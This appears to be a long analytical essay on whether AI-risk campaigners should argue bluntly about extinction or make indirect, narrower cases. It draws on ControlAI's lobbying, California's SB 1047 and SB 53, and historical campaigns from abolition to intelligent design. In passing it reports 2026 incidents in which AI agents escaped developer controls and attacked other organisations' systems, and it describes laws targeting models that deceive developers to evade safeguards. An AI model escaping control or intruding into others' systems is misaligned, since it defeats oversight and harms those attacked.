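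The government refused to back the bill. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, it was still "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. Its answer does not settle whether asking for a ban helped. Advocates of candour could say that the large request made a small one look reasonable. Pragmatists could reply that ministers would have explored narrower measures anyway, and that the ban gave them something easy to reject.

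ControlAI's supporters also have to compete for ministers' attention. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ControlAI had chosen to work on backbenchers first. But ministers decide most of what the British Parliament has time to pass, so a campaign can persuade many backbenchers and still not get a law passed.

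### Canada and Washington

In Canada, one ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. Andrea Miotti (2026) says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings where he, Leahy, Aguirre, Tegmark and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified. Hearings require more effort from politicians than signatures do, and they put blunt testimony on the public record.

In the United States, ControlAI asks directly for a global prohibition. It refuses to support moratoriums on data centres because they don't address extinction, so it gives up the alliance with local residents that other advocates want. By the spring of 2026 it had briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 offices, and it has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to their representatives. These figures measure ControlAI's outreach rather than how many members of Congress agree with it.

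### What the veto of SB 1047 proved

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in California in 2024. He presented it as a light-touch bill that would make the largest developers do the safety testing they had already promised. It aimed to prevent disasters such as AI-assisted weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. A developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and be able to shut its model down. These requirements went further than Soares's later description of the bill as roughly a demand for annual reports.

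The legislature passed the bill over opposition from Google, Meta, OpenAI, many investors and several of California's Democrats in Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller models proved just as dangerous.

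Soares's friend, who had helped draft the bill, concluded that its supporters had asked for too much. On this account, powerful companies fought the bill, and Governor Newsom, who had national ambitions, had to choose between them and the bill. He chose the companies. A weaker bill would have met less opposition from them and been less politically risky for him to sign. Newsom did sign a weaker bill by the same senator a year later, which fits this account well.

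Soares thinks the supporters had said too little about the danger, and Newsom's reasons fit that account too. If you worry about AI that gives bad medical advice or denies people loans, it makes sense to regulate AI by how people use it, and a rule for the biggest models seems arbitrary. Such a rule makes sense if you worry instead about a system too capable for anyone to control. Newsom's arguments suggested the first worry. Perhaps nobody had made him feel the second, because the bill's supporters mostly talked about testing, weapons and infrastructure.

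But he may have heard the second worry and not believed it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, publicly supported the bill, and both had warned of extinction. Or his stated reasons may have had little to do with his decision, in which case neither argument would have persuaded him.

We would expect a veto in 2024 under either account, so it can't help us choose between them. The 2025 law looks like better evidence for the drafter, but more had changed than the bill's strictness. After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who recommended that companies disclose more about their safety work, and the new bill drew on their report. He was therefore signing something close to his own advisers' plan, with the endorsement of Anthropic, one of the leading companies. To find out whether boldness caused the veto of SB 1047, somebody would have had to campaign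 for the same bill under the same governor with a blunter argument.

### The laws that passed

| Bill | Outcome | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Write a safety plan, be able to shut models down, hire yearly auditors, withhold unreasonably dangerous models |
| SB 53, California | Law since 2025 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents to the state, protect employees who warn of catastrophic risks |
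| RAISE Act, New York | Signed in 2025 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois | Law since 2026 | Undergo yearly independent audits, besides duties like those in the other two states |

Wiener presented SB 53 as a law that would support innovation and add sensible guardrails. When Newsom signed it, he talked about protecting communities while the AI industry continued to thrive. OliviaJ would probably have recognised the missing mood in both statements. Alex Bores was somewhat plainer about the RAISE Act, which he said was meant to address catastrophes such as biological attacks, but none of the three based his public case on extinction.

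The text of SB 53 covers some of the central fears of people who worry about extinction, in dry legal language but more openly than the speeches did. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Companies must send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally, which matters if the danger could arise before a product goes on sale. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get round safeguards, if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars' damage, so legislators could support it without believing that everyone might die.

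A modest law can therefore name the danger its supporters fear most, so an advocate for one wouldn't have needed to pretend that her main concern was chatbots or jobs. Pragmatists can fairly cite SB 53 as evidence for asking for less, but it is weaker evidence for hiding one's reasons, because the bill states them.

Modest bills can also be weakened. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this rule and brought the law closer to California's. By contrast, Illinois required outside audits in 2026, which SB 1047 would have done two years earlier. Even if the drafter was right that SB 1047 was too demanding for 2024, at least one of its requirements had become acceptable in another state by 2026. A federal law could still override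 all three states' laws.

### The comparison nobody has made

Nobody has tried both approaches on similar legislators. ControlAI's supporters signed a statement that cost no company anything, while the state legislators voted on bills that companies had paid lobbyists to stop or soften. Most of the British politicians could not pass a law without the government, whereas the American sponsors had colleagues who could pass one and spent years negotiating with them. Even if the arguments had impressed every politician equally, the British campaign would have produced more signatures and the American campaigns more laws.

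ControlAI is well placed to run a fair test because it writes to lawmakers it has never met. It could randomly assign half of those who accept a meeting to a briefing on extinction, and the other half to an equally long briefing on AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. Both briefings would end with the same request. A researcher could then record who signed, who asked questions in Parliament over the next year, and how they voted.

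The test would detect only a large effect. With 80 politicians in each group, about as many as ControlAI met in its first sixteen months, a difference of 15 percentage points in signatures could easily be due to chance. Politicians also talk to one another, so some in the second group would soon hear about extinction from the first. And ControlAI's staff would have to give half their listeners a pitch that they think conceals the main danger. A pragmatic organisation could give those briefings with fewer qualms, if the two organisations were willing to work together.

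Without such a test, nobody knows whether a blunt campaign would have cost the American bills votes or won them stronger provisions.

### Messages, incidents and company leaders

British ministers changed their tone in the second half of 2026. In mid-July, days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a minister answered a question in the Lords about AI legislation. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that he described a "regulation for growth Bill" to help Britain seize AI's opportunities. By then, ControlAI had been briefing parliamentarians for more than a year and a half.

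*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that by October the government wanted to lead the world on AI regulation but couldn't agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the world was at a tipping point. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he called on all nations to ensure that humans keep control of AI, and promised to make this central to Britain's G20 presidency. He did not announce a ban, or any new duty on AI companies in Britain.

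This timing suggests that incidents moved the government more than briefings had. Politicians said so too. Sobel, writing in July, called the OpenAI incident an early warning shot. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports Burnham's disclosure that attackers had used AI tools to cripple the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays people's benefits. That attack was much more like the near-term harms that pragmatists like to talk about than like superintelligence, and Burnham used it in the same appearance to argue for human control of AI.

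In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency had written safety rules. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders's office justified the bill by pointing to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had escaped controls or got into other organisations' computers. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* adds that ten House members from both parties cited similar escapes when they asked for faster action on other AI bills. Both versions of the Sanders bill were still in committee after the November elections.

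But Britain also had a new prime minister by the end of July, and he had given his AI minister a place in cabinet. Some of the change might have happened under him even if no AI agent had gone where it wasn't supposed to.

In the week Sanders introduced his bill, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also addressed the United Nations Security Council, and Dario Amodei spoke at a separate security briefing. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* quotes Amodei saying badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis in the days before his warning, and said what he heard from company leaders and the AI Security Institute had shaped it. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Amodei had just published proposals for testing, outside auditing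 and managing the pace of development.

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, and governments hadn't rushed to impose binding rules on them. In 2026, unlike in 2023, their warnings came with a list of victims. The warnings probably also helped politicians interpret the incidents. If the companies had described the attack on Hugging Face as an ordinary software fault, a busy minister might have believed them.

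The British campaign had at least prepared people for the OpenAI incident. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) shows Sobel asking for binding rules seven months earlier. He already knew the argument about losing control, and ControlAI could draft a ban for him. When the agents escaped, he could say that he had been worried about this kind of thing. An MP who had heard only about biological weapons would have had more to explain. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the incidents, and most people probably first heard of it that way, but the campaign behind it began long before them.

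Incidents and warnings don't persuade every politician. Donald Trump had access to the same news and company leaders, but he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His party and many of his donors wanted faster development, and he regarded AI as a race against China. An advocate who relies on the next disaster to persuade politicians will probably find that some draw the opposite lesson from it.

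Researchers could use Britain's parliamentary records to estimate how much the briefings contributed. ControlAI knows whom it briefed before July 2026 and whom it invited without success. If the two groups spoke about losing control of AI equally often before ControlAI first wrote to them, but the briefed members spoke about it much more often than the others after the incidents, the briefings probably helped. Members who accepted invitations would still differ from those who ignored them, so it would be better to compare members whom ControlAI met in June with members who had agreed to meet but whose appointments happened to be in August.

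## Past campaigns that won by indirect arguments and mixed alliances

Nobody has compared blunt and indirect requests by testing them on similar lawmakers, so people who argue about AI campaigns often turn to history. British abolitionists presented a law against the slave trade as a war measure, American prohibitionists directed wartime anger at German brewers, and advocates of same-sex marriage changed their message after studying what voters thought. All three campaigns won, but they concealed less than admirers of such tactics sometimes suppose.

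### The Foreign Slave Trade Act of 1806

British abolitionists began by saying what they thought. Tens of thousands of people signed petitions against the slave trade in the campaign's first year (Morgan 2010, *Ending the Slave Trade*). The House of Commons voted for gradual abolition in 1792, but the House of Lords did not agree. Revolution in France and a slave revolt in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, then made the cause look dangerous. The campaign's defeat in 1805 was its eleventh in 15 years, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*.

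James Stephen, a maritime lawyer who had joined the abolitionists' committee in 1804, took a less direct approach. He helped William Wilberforce, the movement's parliamentary leader, draft a bill that banned British subjects from supplying slaves to the colonies of France and its allies, according to *Undermining an Empire*, Commonplace's review of Adam Hochschild's history of the movement. Britain was at war with Napoleon, so the bill looked like an attack on French commerce. But Stephen knew it would ruin much of the British slave traders' business, because most of them sold to foreign planters.

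Stephen believed the argument about the war. In October 1805 he had published *War in Disguise*, a pamphlet that urged Britain to stop neutral American ships from trading freely with France, according to American Foreign Relations' *The Continental System*. He wanted both to defeat Napoleon and to end the slave trade, and he led with the aim that more members of Parliament shared.

The government introduced the bill in March 1806. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the attorney general said that it united "humanity and sound policy", but he then spoke almost entirely about policy. He argued that British ships were carrying slaves to the Danish islands, where enemy colonies bought them, and that those colonies were a source of wealth and trained sailors for France.

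Wilberforce intervenes only once in Hansard's reports of the four Commons debates, on 18 April, when he called General Gascoyne, an opponent of the bill, to order. The speaker let Gascoyne continue, and Hansard reports him as saying that the bill was a scheme "indirectly to abolish the slave trade", because its supporters couldn't do so openly. Reporters of the time only summarised speeches, so Wilberforce may have said more, but his near silence would fit UK Parliament's account, in which the abolitionists deliberately played down the bill's importance.

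The plan worked partly because few people were paying attention. Hansard names only one speaker at the committee stage, and he worried about exports. At the third reading Sir Robert Peel, a textile manufacturer, said he was ashamed to have missed the earlier debates and hadn't realised how harmful the bill was. The Commons passed it by 35 votes to 13.

Gascoyne had understood the bill, though, and ministers didn't deny what they wanted. In Hansard's report of that last Commons debate, Charles James Fox, a leader of the government, said he still favoured total abolition and hoped Wilberforce would propose it soon. He doubted that this bill would gradually end the slave trade, but said he would be "ten times more enamoured of it" if it did. In the Lords, the prime minister, Lord Grenville, first made the case about enemy colonies and then, according to Hansard, called the trade cruel and unjust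 and said it ought to end.

By the final debate in the Lords, opponents were calling the bill abolition in disguise. The Bishop of St Asaph replied that he disliked disguises but would fight the trade by any means, "whether by open hostility, or secret stratagem". Grenville said that justice and humanity needed no disguise. Hansard records that the bill then passed by 43 votes to 18.

So the ministers behaved much like the advocate who talks about biological weapons and willingly explains her larger worry. If Fox knew how much of the trade the bill would stop, he was less candid about its effect than about his aim. Stephen and Wilberforce concealed more than the ministers did, since they hoped members wouldn't connect them with the bill.

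### How much of the trade it ended

The Duke of Clarence, who opposed the bill, told the Lords that traders carried more than 22,000 of some 38,000 slaves onward from the British islands to foreign colonies. He described this share, about 58 percent, as "nearly two-thirds". Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning* estimates that the Act destroyed between two-thirds and three-quarters of the British trade, and Morgan puts it at about three-quarters.

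These estimates count different things. Clarence referred to slaves whom traders re-exported from British islands, while Morgan includes the trade to colonies that Britain had captured in the war. A government order of 1805 had already restricted the trade to captured colonies, and the Act made the order more effective. A comparison of 1807 with 1804 therefore shows a larger drop than an estimate of the Act's effect alone. Even by Clarence's figures, a bill that only 48 members of the Commons voted on ended more than half of a very large trade.

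### Whether the quiet bill needed the loud campaign

The ban Stephen wanted on supplying foreigners with slaves had already failed before he wrote *War in Disguise*. Thomas Clarkson, who had travelled the country collecting evidence and signatures, lists it among the failed measures of the 1790s in *The History of the Rise, Progress, and Accomplishment of the Abolition* (1808). The Lords rejected such a bill in 1794, with only a handful of peers in favour. A magazine report, *Parliamentary Proceedings*, shows that Grenville moved to shelve it because he wanted total abolition, not a partial measure. In 1806 he led nearly the same measure through the Lords.

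Morgan points out that by this stage of the war the French navy was at its weakest, and that Haiti's independence in 1804 had made people less afraid that France would take over any trade Britain gave up. Grenville could now say that no other country could carry slaves across the Atlantic without Britain's permission, a claim that would have been much harder to defend in 1794.

The government had changed too. Fox and Grenville, who took office early in 1806, had declared themselves abolitionists long before, so nobody had to trick them into supporting the bill. Years of open argument had produced ministers who understood what Stephen was offering and wanted it. This is the best reason to doubt that his plan would have succeeded without the earlier campaign.

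Other countries ended their slave trades with much less public campaigning. In 1792 Denmark decreed that its slave trade would end in 1803. The finance minister behind the decree was the largest slave owner in the Danish West Indies. The American Congress passed its ban in March 1807 without a major public fight, partly because most southern planters wanted the ban. A country can therefore abolish a slave trade without a mass movement if the trade is small or powerful people gain from ending it. Morgan adds that the Danes acted partly because they expected Britain and France to abolish the trade soon, so the British campaign may have helped even in Denmark.

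Some British planters also stood to gain from the 1806 Act, which would leave their foreign rivals short of labour. Sir William Young called it "a boon" to them, and Lord Holland said that every planter he had spoken to favoured it. These planters resembled the bootleggers in Bruce Yandle's coalition of moralists and profiteers, except that they could state their reason in public. But planters as a group were divided. Jamaica and the Bahamas sent lawyers to oppose the bill, and according to Drescher's *The Fragmentation of Atlantic Slavery and the British Intercolonial Slave Trade*, Wilberforce warned on the eve of full abolition that most established planters still expected to lose money by it.

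If the abolitionists had stopped in May 1806, British ships could have gone on carrying slaves to Britain's own colonies. Fox predicted that opponents would use the Act as an excuse to do nothing more, saying that Parliament had already regulated the trade. In June he asked the Commons to commit itself to abolishing the trade altogether. African Business' *Slavery British MPs in their own words* (2011) quotes him as saying that he would think his life well spent if he did this and nothing else in Parliament. His motion described the trade as contrary to justice, humanity and sound policy, in that order.

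The Act of 1807 followed from that motion. Grenville introduced it for the government, and the abolitionists rented a house in Downing Street to lobby members. According to Hansard, Lord Howick told the Commons that the question had come up so often that every member must know its details. The Commons gave Wilberforce a standing ovation and voted for abolition by 283 to 16. The quiet Act had left traders with less to lose, but Stephen's disguise probably doesn't explain this vote, since everyone now knew what the bill was for.

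History Today's *The Survival of the Nefarious Slave Trade* describes how British traders began evading the law within days, some by sailing under foreign flags. In 1811 Parliament made slave trading a felony punishable by transportation. According to remarks in a later edition of Clarkson's book, *The History of the Rise*, this proved effective in the British dominions, though other countries were still shipping more than 100,000 people a year to Cuba and Brazil. No later Parliament reopened the trade, and in the 1830s abolitionists also won an end to slavery itself in the British colonies.

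### The Anti-Saloon League

Church people in Ohio founded the Anti-Saloon League in 1893, and it judged politicians only by whether they voted "dry", meaning against alcohol. It would back a heavy drinker from either party who voted dry over a sober opponent who didn't. When Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick, weakened one of its bills, the League campaigned against him, and he lost in 1905 although most other Republicans on the ballot won. Politicians in both parties learned that a few thousand organised voters could decide a close election.

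At first the League asked states only to let towns and counties vote on closing their saloons. It then campaigned for statewide bans, and in 1913 it openly demanded a constitutional amendment. A majority of the House of Representatives voted for one in 1914, but an amendment needed two-thirds.

Supporters of Prohibition had very different reasons, and the Anti-Saloon League didn't need them to agree on anything else. Many women wanted to protect families from drunken husbands, and some employers wanted sober workers. Progressives hated the saloons' part in corrupt city politics. Some white southerners wanted to keep alcohol from black people, and many rural Protestants disliked the Catholic immigrants who drank in the cities.

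When America entered the First World War in 1917, the Anti-Saloon League began to argue, correctly, that brewers were using grain that could have fed soldiers and allies. Many big brewers had German names, and prohibitionists accused them of disloyalty. Wayne Wheeler, the League's chief lobbyist, pressed officials to investigate German ownership of breweries. A Senate inquiry also examined money brewers had given to a German-American organisation, which made the accusation easier to believe.

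This was a worse argument than Stephen's, though both appealed to a war. Stephen's bill did stop British ships from supplying enemy colonies, whereas a brewer's German surname had no bearing on whether Americans should be allowed to drink beer. The argument about grain was better, but it could justify a ban only while food was short. Congress nevertheless completed a "wartime" prohibition law in November 1918, ten days after the fighting stopped.

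The First World War probably sped up Prohibition more than it caused it. About half the states already had prohibition laws when America entered the war, and voters had elected a dry Congress in 1916. Congress sent the Eighteenth Amendment to the states in December 1917, and the required three-quarters had ratified it by January 1919.

The Anti-Saloon League openly wanted national prohibition, but many voters didn't know how much would be banned. Its name mentioned only saloons, which many moderate drinkers also disliked. The amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them, so people could support it and still expect to drink beer with dinner. Later in 1919 Congress passed the Volstead Act, which Wheeler had helped to shape and which outlawed even weak beer by setting the limit at half a percent of alcohol. The undefined word "intoxicating" had held the alliance together until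 Congress had to define it, and "AI safety" might work in much the same way.

### Why Prohibition ended

The states repealed Prohibition in December 1933 by ratifying another amendment. Advocates of candour might say that the League had frightened politicians into voting for something they didn't believe in, so the politicians abandoned it as soon as they could. Many congressmen did drink while voting for Prohibition. Support among politicians also collapsed quickly. In 1930, three years before repeal, Senator Morris Sheppard, who helped write the original amendment, said that the country was as likely to repeal it as a hummingbird was to fly to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail.

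But there are other explanations for the repeal of Prohibition. After the Depression began in 1929, the government badly needed the taxes and jobs that a legal alcohol industry could provide. The historian Jack Blocker has argued that these conditions did more to end Prohibition than any inherent flaw in the policy. Some rich opponents also hoped that taxes on alcohol would replace taxes on their incomes. Smuggling, gang violence and corrupt policing had turned former supporters against the law. A large women's organisation also campaigned for repeal, which made it harder for Prohibition's supporters to claim that they spoke for mothers.

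Prohibition did reduce drinking. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated that alcohol consumption initially fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then rose to 60 or 70 percent over the next several years. That was a substantial effect for an unpopular law, but millions of people still broke it.

Like the Prohibitionists, suffragists put pressure on both parties, used the war to advance their cause, and won a constitutional amendment, in 1920. Prohibition was later repealed, but nobody has come close to repealing women's suffrage, which suggests that winning through pressure does not by itself make a law vulnerable to repeal. One difference is that suffrage gave millions of women a vote they could use to defend it, whereas Prohibition took away something millions of people enjoyed and gave criminals a profitable business.

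The League's pressure may still have left Prohibition with few committed supporters when the Depression came, because a congressman who voted dry out of fear had no reason to defend the law once he feared wet voters more. To find out how much this mattered, a historian would need to know what members of Congress privately believed in 1917 and compare how the convinced and the frightened voted in 1933. Some of the support was certainly deep, since Mississippi kept its statewide prohibition until 1966.

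A law that requires a few AI companies to file safety reports would be easier to keep in force than a ban on beer, because voters wouldn't have to change their habits. But legislators who voted for it only to avoid attack ads might drop the requirement once the public lost interest.

### From legal benefits to love

American advocates of same-sex marriage used to talk mostly about rights and benefits. Married people could visit each other in hospital, inherit property and share health insurance, and gay couples couldn't count on any of this, sometimes with terrible results. But they lost nearly every statewide vote on marriage, about 30 of them, including one in California in 2008. Advertisements against the California ban showed hardly any gay couples.

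After that defeat, the campaign group Freedom to Marry, the think tank Third Way and several state organisations compared their findings from polls and focus groups. When researchers asked voters why people like them got married, the voters talked about love and commitment. Asked why gay couples wanted to marry, many of the same voters mentioned rights and benefits, or said they didn't know. They had understood the campaign, and it had given them the impression that gay couples wanted something different from marriage as they knew it.

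Advocates of same-sex marriage changed their message. Couples who had been together for decades talked about the promises they wanted to make to each other. Parents and grandparents said they wanted to dance at a son's wedding. Clergy, veterans and Republicans also appeared, often explaining how they had changed their minds. In 2012 voters in Maine, Maryland and Washington approved same-sex marriage, and Minnesotans refused to ban it in their constitution. Maine's voters had rejected same-sex marriage three years earlier.

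A lawyer who had spent 20 years on inheritance cases might have ranked equal legal treatment first. When she led with love, she was using sincere reframing, because she believed love was a good reason to let people marry and would happily discuss inheritance if anyone asked. Many of the couples weren't reframing when they talked about love, since that was why they wanted to marry. For them, the talk of benefits had been the strategic message.

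The campaign also passes the test of publicity. An advocate could tell a voter, "We used to talk about insurance, but we've realised you didn't know why we wanted to get married," without weakening the message. Advocates were also asking for exactly what they wanted, so someone who voted for marriage because of a grandmother's story wouldn't later discover that the sponsors had been after something else.

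The advertisements' producers preferred likeable, settled couples, and some gay activists complained that the campaign ignored people who didn't want a conventional family or thought other problems more urgent. But leaving these people out didn't require lying about why the couples on screen wanted to marry. By contrast, David Axelrod, Barack Obama's adviser, later wrote that Obama had privately supported same-sex marriage while opposing it in his 2008 presidential campaign, partly because he feared losing religious black voters. Obama said that Axelrod had confused his personal feelings with his position on the policy. If Axelrod was right, Obama hid his aim, unlike the couples in the advertisements.

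The number of votes the new message won is difficult to estimate. Maine's second vote took place in a presidential election, when more young people turn out, and Obama had endorsed same-sex marriage six months before. Gallup's polls also show that support had already risen from 27 percent of Americans in 1996 to more than 40 percent by 2010, while advocates were still talking about benefits. Younger people were replacing older ones, and more Americans had a friend or relative who was openly gay.

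In 2014 the journal *Science* published a study in which a 20-minute talk with a gay canvasser seemed to produce a lasting change in voters' opinions of same-sex marriage. The journal retracted it the next year, after other researchers tried to build on it and found that the data looked invented. Some later studies of long conversations about prejudice did find real effects, but we can't infer from them what a television advertisement did in Maine.

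The Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, by five votes to four, so most states got it from judges rather than from a campaign that had persuaded their voters. Congress added some protection in a 2022 law that a number of Republicans supported. About two-thirds of Americans now approve of same-sex marriage, although Republicans have become less favourable since the early 2020s. The win has lasted so far, and to undo it, opponents would have to take something away from many married couples.

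### Why a list of winners can mislead

People in all three campaigns had spent years arguing openly for the main aim before they won. Opponents knew that Wilberforce wanted abolition, that the League wanted a dry country and that gay couples wanted to marry. Each campaign also found allies who didn't share all its reasons and benefited from circumstances it hadn't caused, such as the state of the French navy, a war in Europe, or a generation of more tolerant voters. None of them shows that a movement can get a lasting law while keeping its aim secret throughout.

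These similarities may not be why the campaigns succeeded. We know about these three because they won, and losing campaigns may have had the same features. In an invented example, 100 campaigns rely on indirect arguments and 10 win, while 100 others argue candidly and 20 win. A writer who studies only the 10 indirect winners may recommend indirect arguments, although candid campaigns were twice as likely to succeed.

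Losing campaigns are also harder to find. Few people write books about clever bills that died in committee, and the supporters of such a bill may never explain their real aim. The bias can also favour candour, because historians will count a campaign as honest if nobody discovered its hidden aim.

The failures within a successful campaign are more informative than its final victory. Abolitionists failed to pass a ban on supplying slaves to foreigners in 1794 but passed one in 1806, so the argument for it wasn't enough by itself. Maine's voters rejected same-sex marriage in 2009 and accepted it in 2012, after the campaign's message and several other things had changed. Such comparisons hold the country and the cause fixed, but they can't show how often the tactic would work for other campaigns.

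A fairer study would start with every bill introduced on a subject over, say, 20 years, before looking at which ones passed. Researchers could record what each bill's supporters said, what they privately wanted and who helped them, and then compare the results. They would have to allow for campaigners choosing tactics to suit their chances. A weak movement may try indirect arguments because candour has already failed, which would make those arguments look worse than they are. Stephen's plan could look better than it was, because it reached Parliament just as committed abolitionists took over the government, and a researcher could easily credit the plan for what the ministers did.

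## Past campaigns whose hidden aims came to light

Opponents recognized the real purpose of James Stephen's bill before the final vote, but it passed anyway because the ministers behind it were happy to admit that they wanted abolition. Exposure is more dangerous for people who don't want to admit their aims. The campaign to teach intelligent design lost a court case partly because of papers its own supporters had written. But the American health care law of 2010 survived recordings of one of its advisers praising the advantages of keeping voters uninformed. And when somebody published climate scientists' private emails in 2009, the scientists suffered even though they had no secret aim.

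### The Wedge document

In 1987 the Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana law that made schools teach "creation science" alongside evolution. Intelligent design, the claim that some features of living things must be the work of an intelligent designer, took its present form soon afterwards. Its supporters usually declined to say who the designer was. In 1996 the Discovery Institute, a think tank in Seattle, set up a centre to develop and promote the idea.

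The centre was more open with potential donors. Religion News Service's *Discovery Institute's Wedge Document described 20-year strategy* (2005) prints extracts from a proposal in which the centre compared materialistic science to a giant tree and its own strategy to a small wedge. The centre wanted to overthrow materialism, the view that only matter and energy exist. NCSE's *A Crystal Anniversary for the Wedge Document* quotes the centre's hope for a science "consonant with Christian and theistic convictions". The plan began with research and books, then moved to publicity, then to conferences, with possible legal help if schools resisted teaching design.

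In early 1999 a Seattle office worker whose boss had given him the proposal to photocopy passed it to a friend, who put it online. Internet Infidels, a website for nonbelievers, reported that the centre's spokesman would not confirm or deny that it was genuine. It also reported that much of the text was already on the centre's own site.

The centre later replied in the Discovery Institute's *The "Wedge Document": "So What?"* It said that the document was an old fundraising proposal and that one of the centre's leading thinkers had since written a book about the wedge strategy. It also said that it had never concealed its wish to overthrow materialism, and that it meant to do so by argument. Many of its fellows believed in God, it added, but they based their case for design on scientific evidence.

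Some of this is fair. A biologist's argument about cells doesn't become false because he goes to church, and anyone who read the centre's website could have learned roughly what it wanted. But many people who heard the centre's arguments didn't know its aims. A parent who heard only that Darwin's theory had gaps would have learned much less about them than a donor did.

### The trial in Dover

In October 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, voted 6–3 to tell biology students about "gaps/problems" in Darwin's theory and about intelligent design. It wanted teachers to read students a short statement that recommended the textbook *Of Pandas and People*. The teachers refused, so administrators read it, and eleven parents sued.

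The US Constitution forbids the government to establish a religion. Under the tests courts used at the time, a judge could strike down the school board's policy if the board's motive was religious, even if the policy's wording wasn't.

In *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School Dist* (2005), Judge John Jones first asked what message an informed observer would take from the policy, and called the leaked proposal "dramatic evidence" of the movement's religious aims. But he thought the textbook's history was probably the strongest evidence. Its early drafts used "creation" and related words about 150 times. Shortly after the Supreme Court's 1987 decision, somebody systematically replaced them with "intelligent design" but left the definition unchanged.

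Jones then examined the board's purpose, relying mainly on its members' own words. The superintendent's notes showed that one member had named creationism as his top issue at a 2002 retreat. Another had complained that a biology textbook was "laced with Darwinism". Several members who voted for the policy admitted that they didn't understand intelligent design. The board had consulted only two outside organisations, one of them the Discovery Institute, and had asked both for legal rather than scientific advice. Jones also found that board members had repeatedly testified untruthfully about these matters, and he treated their falsehoods as further evidence of an improper purpose.

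The parents would therefore probably have won without the leak, but the proposal helped them connect a small-town school board with a national movement. The philosopher Barbara Forrest, who had spent years documenting that movement, explained the connection in court.

The Discovery Institute had publicly asked the board to withdraw its policy. It opposed making schools teach intelligent design, at least for the time being, and had good reason to fear a court case. But the board went ahead, and the court ruled against both the policy and intelligent design, the institute's favourite idea. People who share a cause can't always control who acts on it, or whether others will use their own papers as evidence against somebody else.

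Voters removed eight board members in November 2005, before Jones ruled. The new board didn't appeal, and the district paid $1 million towards the parents' legal costs. Education Week (2005) noted that the ruling was binding in only one federal district, though observers expected it to influence others. Two months after the ruling, Ohio's state school board dropped a lesson plan that encouraged criticism of evolution.

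In Why Evolution Is True's *Has the Discovery Institute changed its mission* (2023), a critic calls the wedge plan a "miserable failure". The centre had hoped scientists would accept intelligent design as an alternative, but they didn't. Exposure can't explain much of that failure, because Jones found that no peer-reviewed research supported the theory. Exposure didn't end the campaign either. In 2008, with the institute's support, Louisiana passed a law that helps teachers use materials critical of evolution and never mentions intelligent design. The Supreme Court has since abandoned the tests Jones used, so a new case might depend less on what a school board privately wanted.

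### Jonathan Gruber's videos

Jonathan Gruber, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a computer model to estimate the effects of different versions of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law. At a conference in October 2013, he explained why he thought it had been possible to pass the law three years earlier.

Judicial Watch's *Obamacare Architect* transcribes Gruber's remarks at length. He said that the bill's writers had worded it in a "tortured way" so that the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, wouldn't count the mandate as a tax. The mandate required people to buy insurance or pay a penalty. Gruber said the bill would have died if the office had called the mandate a tax, and that a bill openly saying healthy people would pay for sick people wouldn't have passed either. "Lack of transparency is a huge political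 advantage," he added, and he mentioned "the stupidity of the American voter or whatever". The tactic clearly fails Kant's publicity test, because by Gruber's account it worked only while voters didn't notice it.

For a year, hardly anyone outside the conference noticed Jonathan Gruber's remarks. The Daily Signal's *Caught on Camera* (2014) reports that the conservative group American Commitment then posted the clip, and other people started looking for more. Within days, TheBlaze's *Yet Another Video Emerges of Obamacare Architect Explaining How to Trick* (2014) reported a third video, in which Gruber said that voters would reject a tax on their own health plans but could easily be persuaded to tax "those evil insurance companies" instead. According to KFF Health News' *Democrats, Republicans Battle Over Jonathan Gruber's Role In Designing Obamacare* (2014), a fourth had appeared by 14 November,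 Republicans were demanding hearings, and Democrats were denying that he had been the law's architect.

In *Written Testimony of Professor Jonathan Gruber* (2014), Gruber told a House committee that he was neither a politician nor a political adviser. He apologised for his remarks and said that his own arrogance was not a flaw in the law. Vermont, which had hired him to study its own health plans, stopped paying him.

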